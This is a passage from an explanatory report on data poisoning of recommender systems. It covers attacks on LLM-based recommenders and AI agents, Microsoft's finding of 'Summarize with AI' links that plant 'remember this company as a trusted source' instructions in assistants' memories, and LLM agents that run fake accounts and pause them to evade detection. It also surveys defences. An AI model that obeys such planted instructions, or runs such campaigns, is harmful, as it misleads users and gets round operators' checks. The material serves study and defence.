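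Fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can't see the whole dataset. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from play counts that Spotify displayed in 2024, long after users had made the playlists. With data from 1% of the playlists, fans achieved more than 85% of the gain possible with full information, and with 0.1% they achieved about half.

These experiments used stored playlists and a model trained once. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no sign in the Spotify data that anyone was already using such a strategy.

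### Is it poisoning?

The fans' campaign is data poisoning by the definition used here, because they change the training data so that the system learns what they want. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner distinguish it from the usual attacks because the fans are genuine users, each makes only one small change to a playlist, and other people lose little. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of the cases where the model recommended it. No particular artist lost much more than others. The researchers also argue that the existing system is hardly neutral, since 80% of the model's recommendations went to 10% of artists.

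The fans are genuine users, but when they put a song where it will most affect the model, they aren't recording where they would like to hear it. LaunchCast's listeners also rated songs strategically, but they did so to change what their own station played. The fans want to change what strangers hear, and the strangers don't know. The fans also take places in a list from other musicians, whereas data strikers put pressure on a company.

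A better argument is that the method does little harm to others, but this may not last. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a famous artist could use the same method, as could one person who controls many playlists. Famous artists have more fans to recruit, so widespread use might increase the inequality the method is meant to reduce. They leave open what would happen if many groups used the method at once.

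Existing platform rules don't settle the question either. The indictment against Smith quotes one streaming service's ban on "artificially promoting Content", which could cover the fans' plan. It also quotes a distributor's definition of manipulation as plays that don't represent genuine listening by real consumers. Fans who listen to their own playlists would not meet that definition.

### What the law covers

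In the United States, an FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from selling or buying fake reviews, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also bans buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots and hijacked accounts. This second ban applies only if the buyer or seller knew or should have known the signs were fake, and if the signs serve to exaggerate someone's importance for commercial gain. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. The rule doesn't make a platform liable merely for hosting other people's fake reviews. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

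Older laws still apply. In its case against Devumi, the FTC relied on its general power to stop deceptive practices. Prosecutors charged Smith under ordinary fraud law, which applied because he had lied to obtain money.

European Union law has banned traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews since May 2022. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon's store, YouTube and TikTok, must assess every year whether their services create certain serious risks, for example to elections or consumer protection, and act to reduce them. The assessment must consider the platform's recommender systems and any deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches. In December 2024, after a Romanian court annulled the first round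 of the country's presidential election, the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok that covered the company's recommender and possible coordinated manipulation.

Fielding (2026) reports in *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures* that the record companies' trade body, IFPI, brought together groups including Universal and Sony in September 2026 to adopt anti-fraud measures. Some important distributors had not signed, according to Houghton (2026) in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, and a fraudster turned away by one distributor can try another, as Smith did.

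Fans who rearrange their own playlists probably fall outside the FTC rule, because the people and their activity are real. A promoter who ran a thousand playlists under fake names would have a much weaker defence, although the recommender would learn the same thing from both sets of playlists.

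## Recommenders built on language models and agents, 2024–2026

Most of the recommenders described so far score the items in a catalogue and show each user the highest-scoring ones. Some newer systems use a language model to choose the items, and some people let a program built on a language model browse, like and buy for them. An attacker can therefore tamper with more kinds of data, including product descriptions and the program's memory.

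### Three newer designs

A generative recommender produces the next item in much the same way as a language model produces the next word. It first gives each item a short code based on the item's text or pictures. In the system that Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, attacked, a digital angle gauge has the code 104, 196, 253 and a digital caliper has 104, 186, 66. The model reads the codes of the items in a user's history, H, and generates the code of the next item one number at a time:

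$$P(c_1,c_2,c_3\mid H)=P(c_1\mid H)\;P(c_2\mid H,c_1)\;P(c_3\mid H,c_1,c_2)$$

The system converts the most probable codes back into items to produce the list of recommendations. Zhang and colleagues cite OneRec, which runs on major short-video platforms, as a sign that such systems have reached industrial use. Like older sequential recommenders, these systems depend on users' histories, but they also depend on the text, pictures and sound used to create the codes.

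Other systems retrieve item descriptions and let a language model choose among them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) studies a version that turns each film's title, genres, tags and description into a list of numbers. The system averages the lists for the films a user has rated, giving more weight to high or recent ratings, and retrieves the films closest to that average. A language model then reorders them. This design can recommend a film that nobody has rated, but it relies on text that sellers and users can often edit.

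An AI agent acts on a site for its user. Xing, He and Li (2026) point out in *The Like Trap* that X, formerly Twitter, offers tools for running an account through an agent. An agent relies on the posts and pages it reads, its saved memory and sometimes messages from other agents. Its likes and purchases also become data for the site's recommender.

### A trigger in the shopping history

AlignPoison, published in October 2026, is an attack on generative recommenders. It links a popular item, the trigger, to an obscure one that the attacker wants to promote, so that people who have just looked at the trigger see the target next. The attacker doesn't know the model, the item codes or any real user's history, but can submit invented histories and see the recommendations that come back. The attack has four steps:

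1. Choose a popular trigger, for example from a best-seller list, and a target.
2. Submit short histories to the recommender and count how often each item appears in the results.
3. Look for openings of one or two items after which the recommender already ranks the trigger highly. Prefer openings made of items that appeared often in step 2, since real users are more likely to have them in their histories.
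4. Add fake histories to the training data, each consisting of an opening, the trigger and the target, in that order.

Each opening Q receives a score U(Q), which combines the trigger's rank after Q with how common the items in Q are. The opening's share of the fake histories is proportional to $e^{U(Q)/\alpha}$. If α is 0.5, an opening with a score of 1.0 gets about 2.7 times as many histories as one with a score of 0.5. Spreading the histories across openings keeps the attack from depending on a single one.

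Zhang and colleagues tested the attack offline on two sets of Amazon reviews, for industrial and office products, and on a set of short videos. They chose targets from the least popular 20% of items and triggers from the 20 most popular. For test histories that ended with the trigger, the table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the share for which the target appeared in the top ten.

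| Dataset | Fake share of training histories | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

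Much of the effect comes from putting the trigger directly before the target, which an attacker can do without any queries. For both kinds of product, the chosen openings help more at a rate of 0.5% than at 1%, and for office products they add almost nothing at 1%. For the short videos, they at least double the effect at both rates. Choosing openings only for their popularity did worse on the office data than choosing them at random.

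In one example from the industrial products, the user's history consisted of cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper, which was the trigger. The target, a metal clamp, was not among the 50 recommendations before the attack but ranked first afterwards.

A true backdoor would promote the target only after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't establish this, because the target might also have become more common in other people's recommendations. They found that users whose histories didn't end with a trigger still got recommendations of about the same quality, with a small drop for the short videos. But that test checks whether the model still predicts what people chose next, and adding the target in tenth place would hardly affect the result.

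The attacker also needs a recommender that accepts invented histories. On a site that makes recommendations only to accounts, the attacker would have to create accounts and act out each history, which the operator might notice. On the short-video data, an attack limited to 100 queries worked almost as well as one with no limit. A detector from 2015, set to flag 1% of real users, caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, no better than flagging accounts at random.

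### Altered tags

AlignPoison leaves the description of every item unchanged. In the Poison-RAG attack, by contrast, the attacker changes only the films' tags, aiming to make obscure films more prominent and popular ones less so. To demote a popular film, the attacker looks for tags that are typical of obscure films but still suit this one. The score of tag t for film i is

$$\log\frac{P(t\mid\text{obscure})}{P(t\mid\text{popular})}\times s(t,i)$$

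where s is the similarity between the tag and the film. A tag that is four times as common among obscure films, with a similarity of 0.5, scores 0.69. A tag that is ten times as common but has a similarity of only 0.2 scores 0.46, so the attacker prefers the first. To promote an obscure film, the attacker swaps the two probabilities.

Nazary and colleagues tested this offline on a small MovieLens dataset with 365 users and 3,079 films. When the attacker drew each film's new tags from similar films, a measure of how strongly the recommendations favoured popular films fell by 1% to 6%. Drawing every film's tags from the same pool backfired, raising the measure by about 50% to 100%.

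The effect on recommendation quality was also small. Before the language model reordered the list, the hit rate for popular films fell from 32.3% to 30.2% when the attacker altered one tag per film. Those rates match a drop from 62 to 58 hits out of 192, so chance could explain the difference. After reordering, the rate was still lower with the attack, at 25.5% compared with 27.1% without it.

Nazary and colleagues tried to demote popular films and promote obscure ones. Demotion worked a little, but promotion failed. The hit rate for obscure films fell from 9.1% to 4.5%, which matches six hits out of 66 falling to three. They conclude that popular films are easier to manipulate than obscure ones, but because each group had a different goal, the experiment doesn't show which would be easier to push in the same direction.

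The finding also can't be extended to attacks that use fake behaviour. AlignPoison promoted items from the bottom fifth of the catalogue, and in Lam and Riedl's experiments the films with the fewest ratings were the easiest to promote. Changing an obscure film's tags moves it closer to some users' tastes, but it still competes with every other film that suits those tastes. In the tag attack, the attacker was changing the other films' tags too. A real seller would usually control only its own listings and could rewrite their descriptions as well as their tags.

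*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) also found that carefully designed changes to item text can alter recommendations. It recommends checking where such text comes from.

### Fake accounts run by agents

Language models can also run the fake accounts. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes AGAS, in which one agent coordinates many others, each with its own fake account. AGAS can change its plan during the attack. Two earlier attacks also used language models. AgentSA gives each fake account an agent that works alone, and AgentAttack uses a planner that chooses among fake profiles generated in advance.

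At the start of each round, the coordinator gives every fake account one of four roles. Some accounts explore by rating ordinary items to see how the recommender responds. Some rate ordinary items only to look normal, some promote the target, and the rest do nothing. The coordinator then checks whether the target has risen in the recommendations shown to these accounts.

The coordinator also uses this feedback to guess what kind of recommender it is attacking. If rating the target directly makes it rise, the coordinator assumes a system like matrix factorisation and keeps rating the target directly. If not, it assumes a system that passes information along links between users and items, and has its accounts rate items that connect the target with likely buyers. When progress stalls or the site appears to be ignoring the fake ratings, the coordinator slows the attack and pauses the most suspicious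 accounts.

Nguyen and colleagues ran all their tests on stored datasets. The table shows the percentage of real users whose ten recommendations from a matrix factorisation system included an unpopular target. All the attacks used the same number of fake accounts.

| Dataset | No attack | Best earlier attack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 0.18 | 1.36 | 4.00 |
| Netflix | 0.06 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
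| Amazon | 0.04 | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Among the 943 users of the MovieLens dataset, 4% is about 38 people, compared with 13 for the best earlier attack. The size of this advantage is uncertain. In a separate comparison of language models, AGAS reached 4.2% of users and AgentAttack reached 3.5%, both with Claude Opus 4.5. That lead is less than a fifth, while the lead in the table is nearly threefold. With Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, AGAS still reached 2.2%.

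AGAS also takes less time and computation to prepare. It got a target into the top ten in about 24 minutes, using tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). AgentAttack needed millions of tokens, and attacks that train their own models needed hours. An attack on a real service would probably take much longer, because AGAS works in up to 18 rounds and the recommender has to take in the new ratings before the coordinator can learn from them. If the service retrains once a day, 18 rounds take more than two weeks.

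Nguyen and colleagues call the attack black-box, but their published procedure lists the table of real users' interactions among its inputs. To find the connecting items, the coordinator ranks items by how often real users linked to the target have rated them. Outsiders often can't see those ratings.

A version of Mehta and Nejdl's principal-component detector caught 30% of the AGAS accounts on the smaller MovieLens dataset, compared with 76% to 79% for three earlier attacks. But the detectors' accuracy, precision and recall for AGAS on that dataset are consistent with each other only if about half of the tested accounts were fake. In the tests of different attack sizes, fake accounts made up only 0.5% to 3% of users, and the detectors' precision would be much lower at those shares.

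### Leading an agent by its likes

*The Like Trap* describes an attack on a user's agent. The attacker writes a series of posts that start close to the interests in the user's profile and gradually move away from them. If the agent likes the early posts, the recommender shows it similar ones, including later posts in the series. The attacker publishes all the posts at once and doesn't need access to the user's account.

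The simulated platform scores a post p for user u by

$$s(u,p)=\mathrm{sim}(u,p)\times\Big[1+\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q\in L}\mathrm{sim}(p,q)\Big]$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and L holds the posts the agent liked most recently, five by default. Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.60 to the recent likes, for a score of 1.28. A planted post with a similarity of only 0.68 to the profile, but 0.95 to the recent likes, scores 1.33 and ranks higher.

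The formula also limits how far the attacker can lead the agent. The bracket can't exceed 2, so a planted post with profile similarity σ scores at most 2σ. Under the assumptions of Xing and colleagues, an ordinary post that only just qualifies for the feed, with profile similarity $\sigma_\star$, scores $\sigma_\star(1+\sigma_\star\sigma)$. The planted post can therefore compete only if

$$\sigma\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_\star}{2-\sigma_\star^2}$$

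If $\sigma_\star$ is 0.80, the lowest possible σ is about 0.59. The attacker can make the feed less relevant to the user but can't fill it with completely unrelated posts.

Xing and colleagues tested six language models by simulating 50 users separately, each with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones in five stages. In each of 400 rounds, the platform picked ten posts at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed them to the agent. On average, posts from the last stage first filled half of the feed after 179 to 247 rounds. Of the 200 planted posts, 48 to 68 qualified only because of the agent's earlier likes, and the agent liked 32 to 57 of those.

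Some planted posts included cues meant to attract the agent, such as a sentence suggesting expertise. Most models liked these posts more often than ordinary ones. The attack also worked on GPT-5.4-nano, which liked them about as often as ordinary posts, because even an ordinary rate of likes shifts the score.

The gradual approach mattered less than the theory suggests. When the attacker used only posts from the last stage, 40 of the 50 users still saw some of them, and with more stages all 50 did. The agents also liked ordinary posts that resembled the planted ones, which may have partly made up for the missing stages.

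In another simulation, Xing and colleagues reused their planted posts with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The posts again made up a large part of the feed. The agent could only like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing, and it kept no memory between rounds.

A real platform would have far more than 2,000 ordinary posts, so more of them would closely match a user's interests, and the planted posts would need a higher similarity to compete. Real platforms also rank posts partly by recency and popularity, which the simulation left out.

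The Like Trap works through the likes in one user's history, without changing the recommender's formula or any model's training. It resembles profile pollution, except that the victim's own agent adds the misleading likes. If the platform later trains a model on those likes, they could affect other users too.

### How planted ideas spread between agents

In some experimental recommenders, every user and every item has its own agent. A film's agent keeps a written description of the film, a user's agent keeps a written profile of the user's tastes, and both agents update these texts each time they interact. False information added to one film's description can therefore spread to a user's profile and then to the descriptions of other films.

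Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, studied how the number of connections affects this spread. They used AgentCF to simulate 100 MovieLens users. In the main tests, the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents. In one attack, these agents promoted an obscure idea such as Letterist cinema, an experimental film movement. The table shows the percentage of the other agents whose notes came to include the idea.

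| Films per user and turn | Films in the catalogue | User agents | Film agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 32.2 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 30.3 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 22.4 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 30.3 | 76.9 |

More contact between agents helped the planted idea spread among films, but not consistently among users. Hu and colleagues suggest that extra contact with honest agents also gives an agent more chances to correct itself. Systems built on newer language models were harder to attack, possibly because those models were better at rejecting the idea.

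Ideas planted in film descriptions reached users directly and then spread back to other films, while those planted in users' notes reached films but did not spread easily to other users. Attacks that only changed the wording of a description were much less effective than those that added a new idea, because the agents rewrote the text at each update and removed the odd wording.

In another attack, compromised agents tried to extract personal details from user agents. The details leaked faster when these agents dealt with more films per turn. In the long run, leakage was nearly the same for two and three films per turn, and well below that for one. Catalogue size made almost no difference.

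These results come from one small film dataset, and another language model judged whether each agent's notes were contaminated. Few outside attackers could control a quarter of the agents on a large service, but on a marketplace where sellers write the instructions for their own products' agents, a group of sellers might control that share within a narrow category.

### Instructions planted in assistants' memories

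Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that companies have tried to plant recommendations in the memories of deployed AI assistants. Many assistants save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations.

The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages or sent similar links by email. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company months later, when the user has forgotten the button.

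Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security company. Free software for adding such buttons to a website was already available and was marketed as a way to appear in more AI answers.

Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded or whether any assistant's recommendations changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells tools for detecting such links, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

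Microsoft calls this poisoning, but unlike poisoned training data, the planted instruction leaves the model unchanged and affects only the person who clicked, so a company has to reach each customer separately. It can take effect at once, without retraining. The victim can also undo it, since most assistants let users view and delete saved information. A shopper whose recommendations were changed by AlignPoison's fake histories has nothing to delete, because the false records belong to other accounts.

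## Detecting and limiting poisoned data, 2018–2026

Operators of recommender systems are responsible for removing fake histories from their data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 46 papers on defences and divides the defences into filters that remove suspicious data before training and training methods that reduce the effect of bad data. Operators can also act before filtering, when they decide which data to accept, and after training, when they see what the system recommends.

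### Collecting the data

An operator can deter fake accounts by making them cost more to open and run than they earn. At half a cent per play, each of Michael Smith's streaming accounts could earn about $95 a month, so an $11 subscription fee would hardly have deterred him. If the service had also paid for no more than 60 plays a day per account, each account would have earned $9 a month and lost money. But someone who plays music through an eight-hour working day hears more than 100 songs, so the cap would cost musicians income from some real listening.

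Limits on ratings work similarly. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *PORE* that a fake user who rated all 1,682 films in the smaller MovieLens dataset would add ratings equal to 1.7% of the real total. The average real user rated 106 films, and a fake user held to that number would add only about 0.1%. Careful attackers may stay under such a limit anyway, and *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) assumes that they do.

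The operator can also record where each interaction came from, including the account, device, time and the list shown on the screen. These records help the operator find other data from the same source later, but they don't stop an attack.

Withheld data leave no suspicious record to examine, so the operator has to look at the pattern of gaps. In the earlier example of 100 homes, 25 of the 50 expensive homes have no income figure, while every cheap home has one. If the gaps were random, the chance of all 25 falling on expensive homes would be about one in two billion. Such a pattern doesn't prove an attack, since sellers of expensive homes might have their own reasons for leaving the field blank.

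When someone withholds whole records, there are no blanks to count, but serial numbers can reveal the omission. If a sensor numbers and signs its readings, a provider who drops reading 4,017 leaves a gap between 4,016 and 4,018.

### Looking for fake accounts

Newer detectors can learn more complicated patterns than the early ones, but many still need examples of fake accounts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested two newer detectors, GraphRfi and LLM4Dec, in *Improving the Shortest Plank*. GraphRfi uses a graph network to describe each account, partly by the items it rated and the other accounts that rated them. A set of decision trees then uses these descriptions to estimate which accounts are fake. LLM4Dec uses a language model and information about the items, so it might flag a reading history that makes little sense even if its statistics look ordinary. *LoRec* (2024) uses a language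 model to protect recommenders that learn from the order of users' actions. Its training included examples of the bandwagon attack.

An operator with no labelled fake accounts can search for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. Suppose each of three obscure films has ratings from one user in 10,000. If people chose the films independently of one another, the chance that a given user had rated all three would be one in a trillion. Finding 50 such accounts among a million would therefore suggest coordination, although they could also belong to fans of the same little-known director.

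Small attacks make false alarms a bigger problem. *IndirectAD* (2025) links its target item to a trigger item that the intended audience already likes, and reports that this can work when fakes make up only 0.05% of profiles. On a service with a million real users, that is about 500 fake accounts. A detector that catches 95% of them can wrongly flag only about one real user in 2,100 before most of its flags are false.

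*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) argues that filters cannot catch most fake data without also removing normal data. It also attributes much of recommenders' vulnerability to a shortage of real data. If so, a poor filter can make an attack stronger. Suppose an obscure film has 20 real ratings and 10 fake ones, and the filter mistakes the film's fans for fake users. If it removes 14 real ratings and five fake ones, the share of ratings that are fake rises from a third to 45%.

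### Discounting surprising clicks

An operator can judge single clicks, rather than whole accounts, during training. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for handling honest mistakes, such as clicking on a news story and leaving within ten seconds. The researchers noticed that early in training a recommender predicts such clicks less accurately than good ones, although it eventually memorises both.

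The usual loss for a click is −ln ŷ, where ŷ is the probability the model gave it. A click the model thought 80% likely has a loss of 0.22, and one it thought 5% likely has a loss of 3.0. Wang and colleagues offer two ways to use this. One ignores the clicks with the largest losses. The share it ignores starts at zero and grows with each training step T up to a cap:

$$\epsilon(T)=\min(\alpha T,\ \epsilon_{\max})$$

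The other keeps every click but multiplies each click's loss by $\hat y^{\beta}$. With β = 0.25, the two clicks above get weights of 0.95 and 0.47.

They tested three recommenders on news clicks, book purchases and restaurant reviews, after removing the bad interactions from the test data. Ignoring high-loss interactions improved the recommendations by 5% to 13% on average, depending on the recommender. In the book data, the method discarded nearly half of the purchases that buyers had rated below three stars, but about 90% of everything it discarded was good. Discarding at random would have been about half as accurate at picking out bad purchases.

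Wang and colleagues checked whether this filtering hurt inactive users, who have little data to spare, and found that their recommendations improved too. But they grouped users by how much they had bought or reviewed, not by how unusual their tastes were. Suppose one romance reader in 20 also buys welding manuals, and the model gives such a purchase a 5% chance. The purchase's loss is then about 13 times that of a typical purchase, so the filter removes it even if the reader wanted the book. Because the model learns nothing from that purchase, the loss on the next one like it is just as high.

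Fake users can evade this filter by coordinating. If 100 of them pair the target item with the same best-seller, the pairing becomes common and the model soon learns to predict it. The filter may then keep the fake users and discard a real user with unusual interests, such as a lone welder.

### Training for the worst case

Adversarial training deliberately disturbs a model while it learns, so that small disturbances later do less harm. He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, applied it to matrix factorisation trained with Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR). BPR takes an item i that a user chose and an item j that the user didn't, and tries to give i the higher score:

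$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\sigma(\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{uj})$$

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. He and colleagues add the loss that the model would have after the most harmful small shift Δ in its user and item vectors:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(\theta+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(\theta+\Delta)$$

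Suppose each vector is a single number, with 2 for the user, 1 for the chosen item and 0.4 for the other item. The chosen item leads by 2 × (1 − 0.4), or 1.2. If each number can move by 0.1, the worst shift changes them to 1.9, 0.9 and 0.5, which reduces the lead to 1.9 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.76. Training on both losses pushes the model towards leads that survive such shifts. Xie and colleagues later used the same idea for attacks, designing fake users against a deliberately shifted surrogate model.

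On Gowalla check-ins, the worst shifts of size 0.5 reduced ranking quality by 26.3% after ordinary training, compared with 2.9% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also improved recommendations without any shift, by an average of 11.2% over three datasets. He and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training data too closely.

These tests moved the vectors directly and didn't add fake users. Fake users also move vectors, so some of the protection should carry over. But a hundred fake profiles can move an obscure item's vector much further than ε, the limit used in training, and raising ε soon makes recommendations worse.

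Later versions vary the size of the shift from user to user. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks were more likely to affect users whose behaviour the model fitted well. A model that learns these users' connections in detail also learns the false connections the attacker planted. Their method, Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT), is meant to give these users larger shifts. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) proposes PamaCF, which sets the shift according to the length of the user's vector. A shift of 0.5 changes a vector of length 5 by a tenth and a vector of length 1 by half.

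### How the defences compare

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed more than 40 countermeasures and found that earlier work had not systematically matched them to the attacks they stop. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show why this matching matters. They added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones to promote five unpopular items, none of which had been in anyone's top 50 recommendations. The table shows, for LightGCN on Yelp data, the percentage of real users who then had a given target item in their top 50. The "neural" attack was designed for neural-network recommenders.

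| Defence | Random attack | Bandwagon attack | Neural attack | Tang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.45 | 1.76 |
| Denoising | 0.06 | 1.61 | 3.94 | 5.97 |
| GraphRfi | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.60 |
| He and colleagues' training | 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| VAT | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

This denoising method removes interactions in which the user's and item's vectors don't match. It nearly eliminated the random attack but more than tripled the effect of Tang and colleagues' attack, probably because its fake users fitted the model better than some real users did. *LoRec* also reports that denoising helped Tang and colleagues' attack, but less, raising its success from 0.86% to 1.13%.

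VAT did best overall but only roughly halved the effect of the strongest attack. GraphRfi was trained on examples of the random attack but did not reduce its effect here, though it did on Gowalla with the same recommender. On news data with matrix factorisation, LLM4Dec reduced the bandwagon attack's success from 0.17% to 0.08%, and VAT reduced it to 0.03%.

The filters also made recommendations worse when there was no attack. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, the hit rate fell from 11.4% without a defence to 10.5% with denoising and 10.4% with GraphRfi. It rose to 13.1% with He and colleagues' adversarial training and 13.4% with VAT. Adversarial training does not seem to harm recommendations for honest users on average, although an average could hide losses among people with unusual tastes. LLM4Dec barely changed the hit rate on the news data.

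These results could change if the attacker knows about the defence. Zhang and colleagues adapted the neural attack to the defences, and report that VAT did better against the adapted version than against the original. This suggests that the adaptation was weak, since an attacker who knows about a defence can still use the original attack. Zhang and colleagues couldn't adapt Tang and colleagues' attack, because it depends closely on the loss function.

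Xie and colleagues tested three defences in 2026. When the attacker promoted popular films to a chosen group of MovieLens users, PamaCF was the best of the three in all 12 cases, but it reduced the attack's effect by only 11% to 39%. Six cases used older attacks, and six used versions of the same attacks that Xie and colleagues had improved. Each improved attack had more effect against PamaCF than its older version had with no defence. The attackers designed their fake data to work on unfamiliar recommenders, and PamaCF might reduce the effect even less if an attacker also planned for it.

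### Voting over many small models

Jia and colleagues call this contest between attacks and defences a cat-and-mouse game, and they designed PORE to end it with a proof. Their method can be used with any recommender:

1. Draw many random subsets of s users each.
2. Train a separate model on each subset.
3. For each user, say Alice, let every model whose subset includes her vote for one item.
4. Recommend the ten items with the most votes.

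Suppose there are 10,000 real users and 100 fake ones. A random subset of 50 has about a 61% chance of containing no fakes, while a subset of 500 has only a 0.6% chance. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every model trained on a fake user votes exactly as the attacker wants.

To push an item off Alice's list, the attacker needs ten other items with at least as many votes, which is impossible if the item has more than one eleventh (about 9%) of all votes. With subsets of 50, an item chosen by 20% of the clean models has about 12% of all votes, so it stays on the list whatever the fake profiles contain. With subsets of 500, an item chosen by every clean model gets only 0.6% of all votes from them, so the guarantee no longer holds.

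Jia and colleagues' theorem implies that PORE cannot guarantee even one of the ten items once the number of fakes passes a certain limit. The first two rows below use the default subset sizes from their experiments.

| Real users | Users per subset | Most fakes with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 943 (smaller MovieLens) | 200 | 10 |
| 6,040 (larger MovieLens) | 500 | 27 |
| 10,000 (the example) | 50 | 500 |
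| 10,000 (the example) | 500 | 46 |

These limits assume that all the clean models agree, so in practice the guarantees cover fewer fakes. Xie and colleagues added 60 fakes to the larger MovieLens dataset, more than twice the limit for subsets of 500. An operator could choose smaller subsets, but a model that learns from very few users may make poor recommendations.

In Jia and colleagues' tests without an attack, accuracy was about the same for all the subset sizes they tried. Larger subsets gave a stronger guarantee against one or two fake users, presumably because models trained on more users agree more, but the guarantee weakened faster as fake users were added. PORE's recommendations were about as accurate as those of a single model trained on all users. With an item-based method on the larger dataset, 26.3% of PORE's recommendations matched films in the users' hidden test data, compared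 with 27.0% for the single model. With BPR, the figures were 36.3% for PORE and 32.4% for the single model.

An earlier voting method, which Jia and colleagues adapted from classifiers, lost its whole guarantee when a single fake user was added to a MovieLens dataset with ten million ratings. PORE kept some of its guarantee on that dataset, but it needs a lot of computation. The main experiments trained 100,000 models, while the ten-million-rating test used only 1,000. The operator also has to calculate the guarantee from clean data, which is hard if it suspects its data are already poisoned.

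PORE guarantees how many good items stay on the list but does not limit what takes the other places, which is the bigger problem for a seller's competitors. In the example with subsets of 50, the models whose subsets include a fake have 39% of the votes. If they all recommend the target, it will probably appear on Alice's list. The seller would then have the place it wanted, even if her other nine recommendations were safe. Jia and colleagues leave a guarantee against promotion to future work.

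### After the recommendations go out

Fake accounts can look ordinary, but a promotion attack fails unless people see the target item more often. An operator can therefore track how often the system recommends each item. Many items rise for innocent reasons. With 100,000 items and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations above normal, chance alone would set off about 135 alarms each week. To narrow the list, the operator could train a second model without the accounts opened in the past month and look for items that lose most of their recommendations. An attacker with older accounts would escape this check.

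A service can also fill a few recommendation slots with items chosen at random. It then knows each item's propensity exactly, and an attacker can't choose when the target appears there. If the catalogue has 100,000 items and each visit includes one random slot, a fake account that visits ten times a day will see the target in that slot about once in 27 years. Together, 500 such accounts would see it there about once every 20 days.

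Random places make recommendations less useful, because most people don't want a random item. They also provide little information about any one product. To measure a click rate of about 2% with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point, the service has to show an item about 3,100 times, which would take some 310 million random places. If an item is already under suspicion, showing it to 3,100 users picked at random would take far fewer places.

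Once the operator finds the fakes, it can delete them and go back to a model trained before they arrived, but this also discards whatever the system has learned from real users since then. If the operator keeps the newer data, some of the damage may remain, as with the song that kept its lead after the service deleted its fake plays.

Retraining from scratch without the fake accounts removes their direct influence but can take a long time. An operator could instead split its users among 20 models and retrain only those whose training data included a fake. If 100 fakes were assigned at random, though, almost all 20 models would need retraining. Grouping users by the week they registered would work better if the fakes had all registered at about the same time.

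PORE would make this step easier. In the example with subsets of 50, the operator could drop the 39% of models whose subsets included a fake and count the votes of the rest, without retraining. Influence functions, which some attackers use, are another shortcut, but they give only an approximate result.

### What services are known to do

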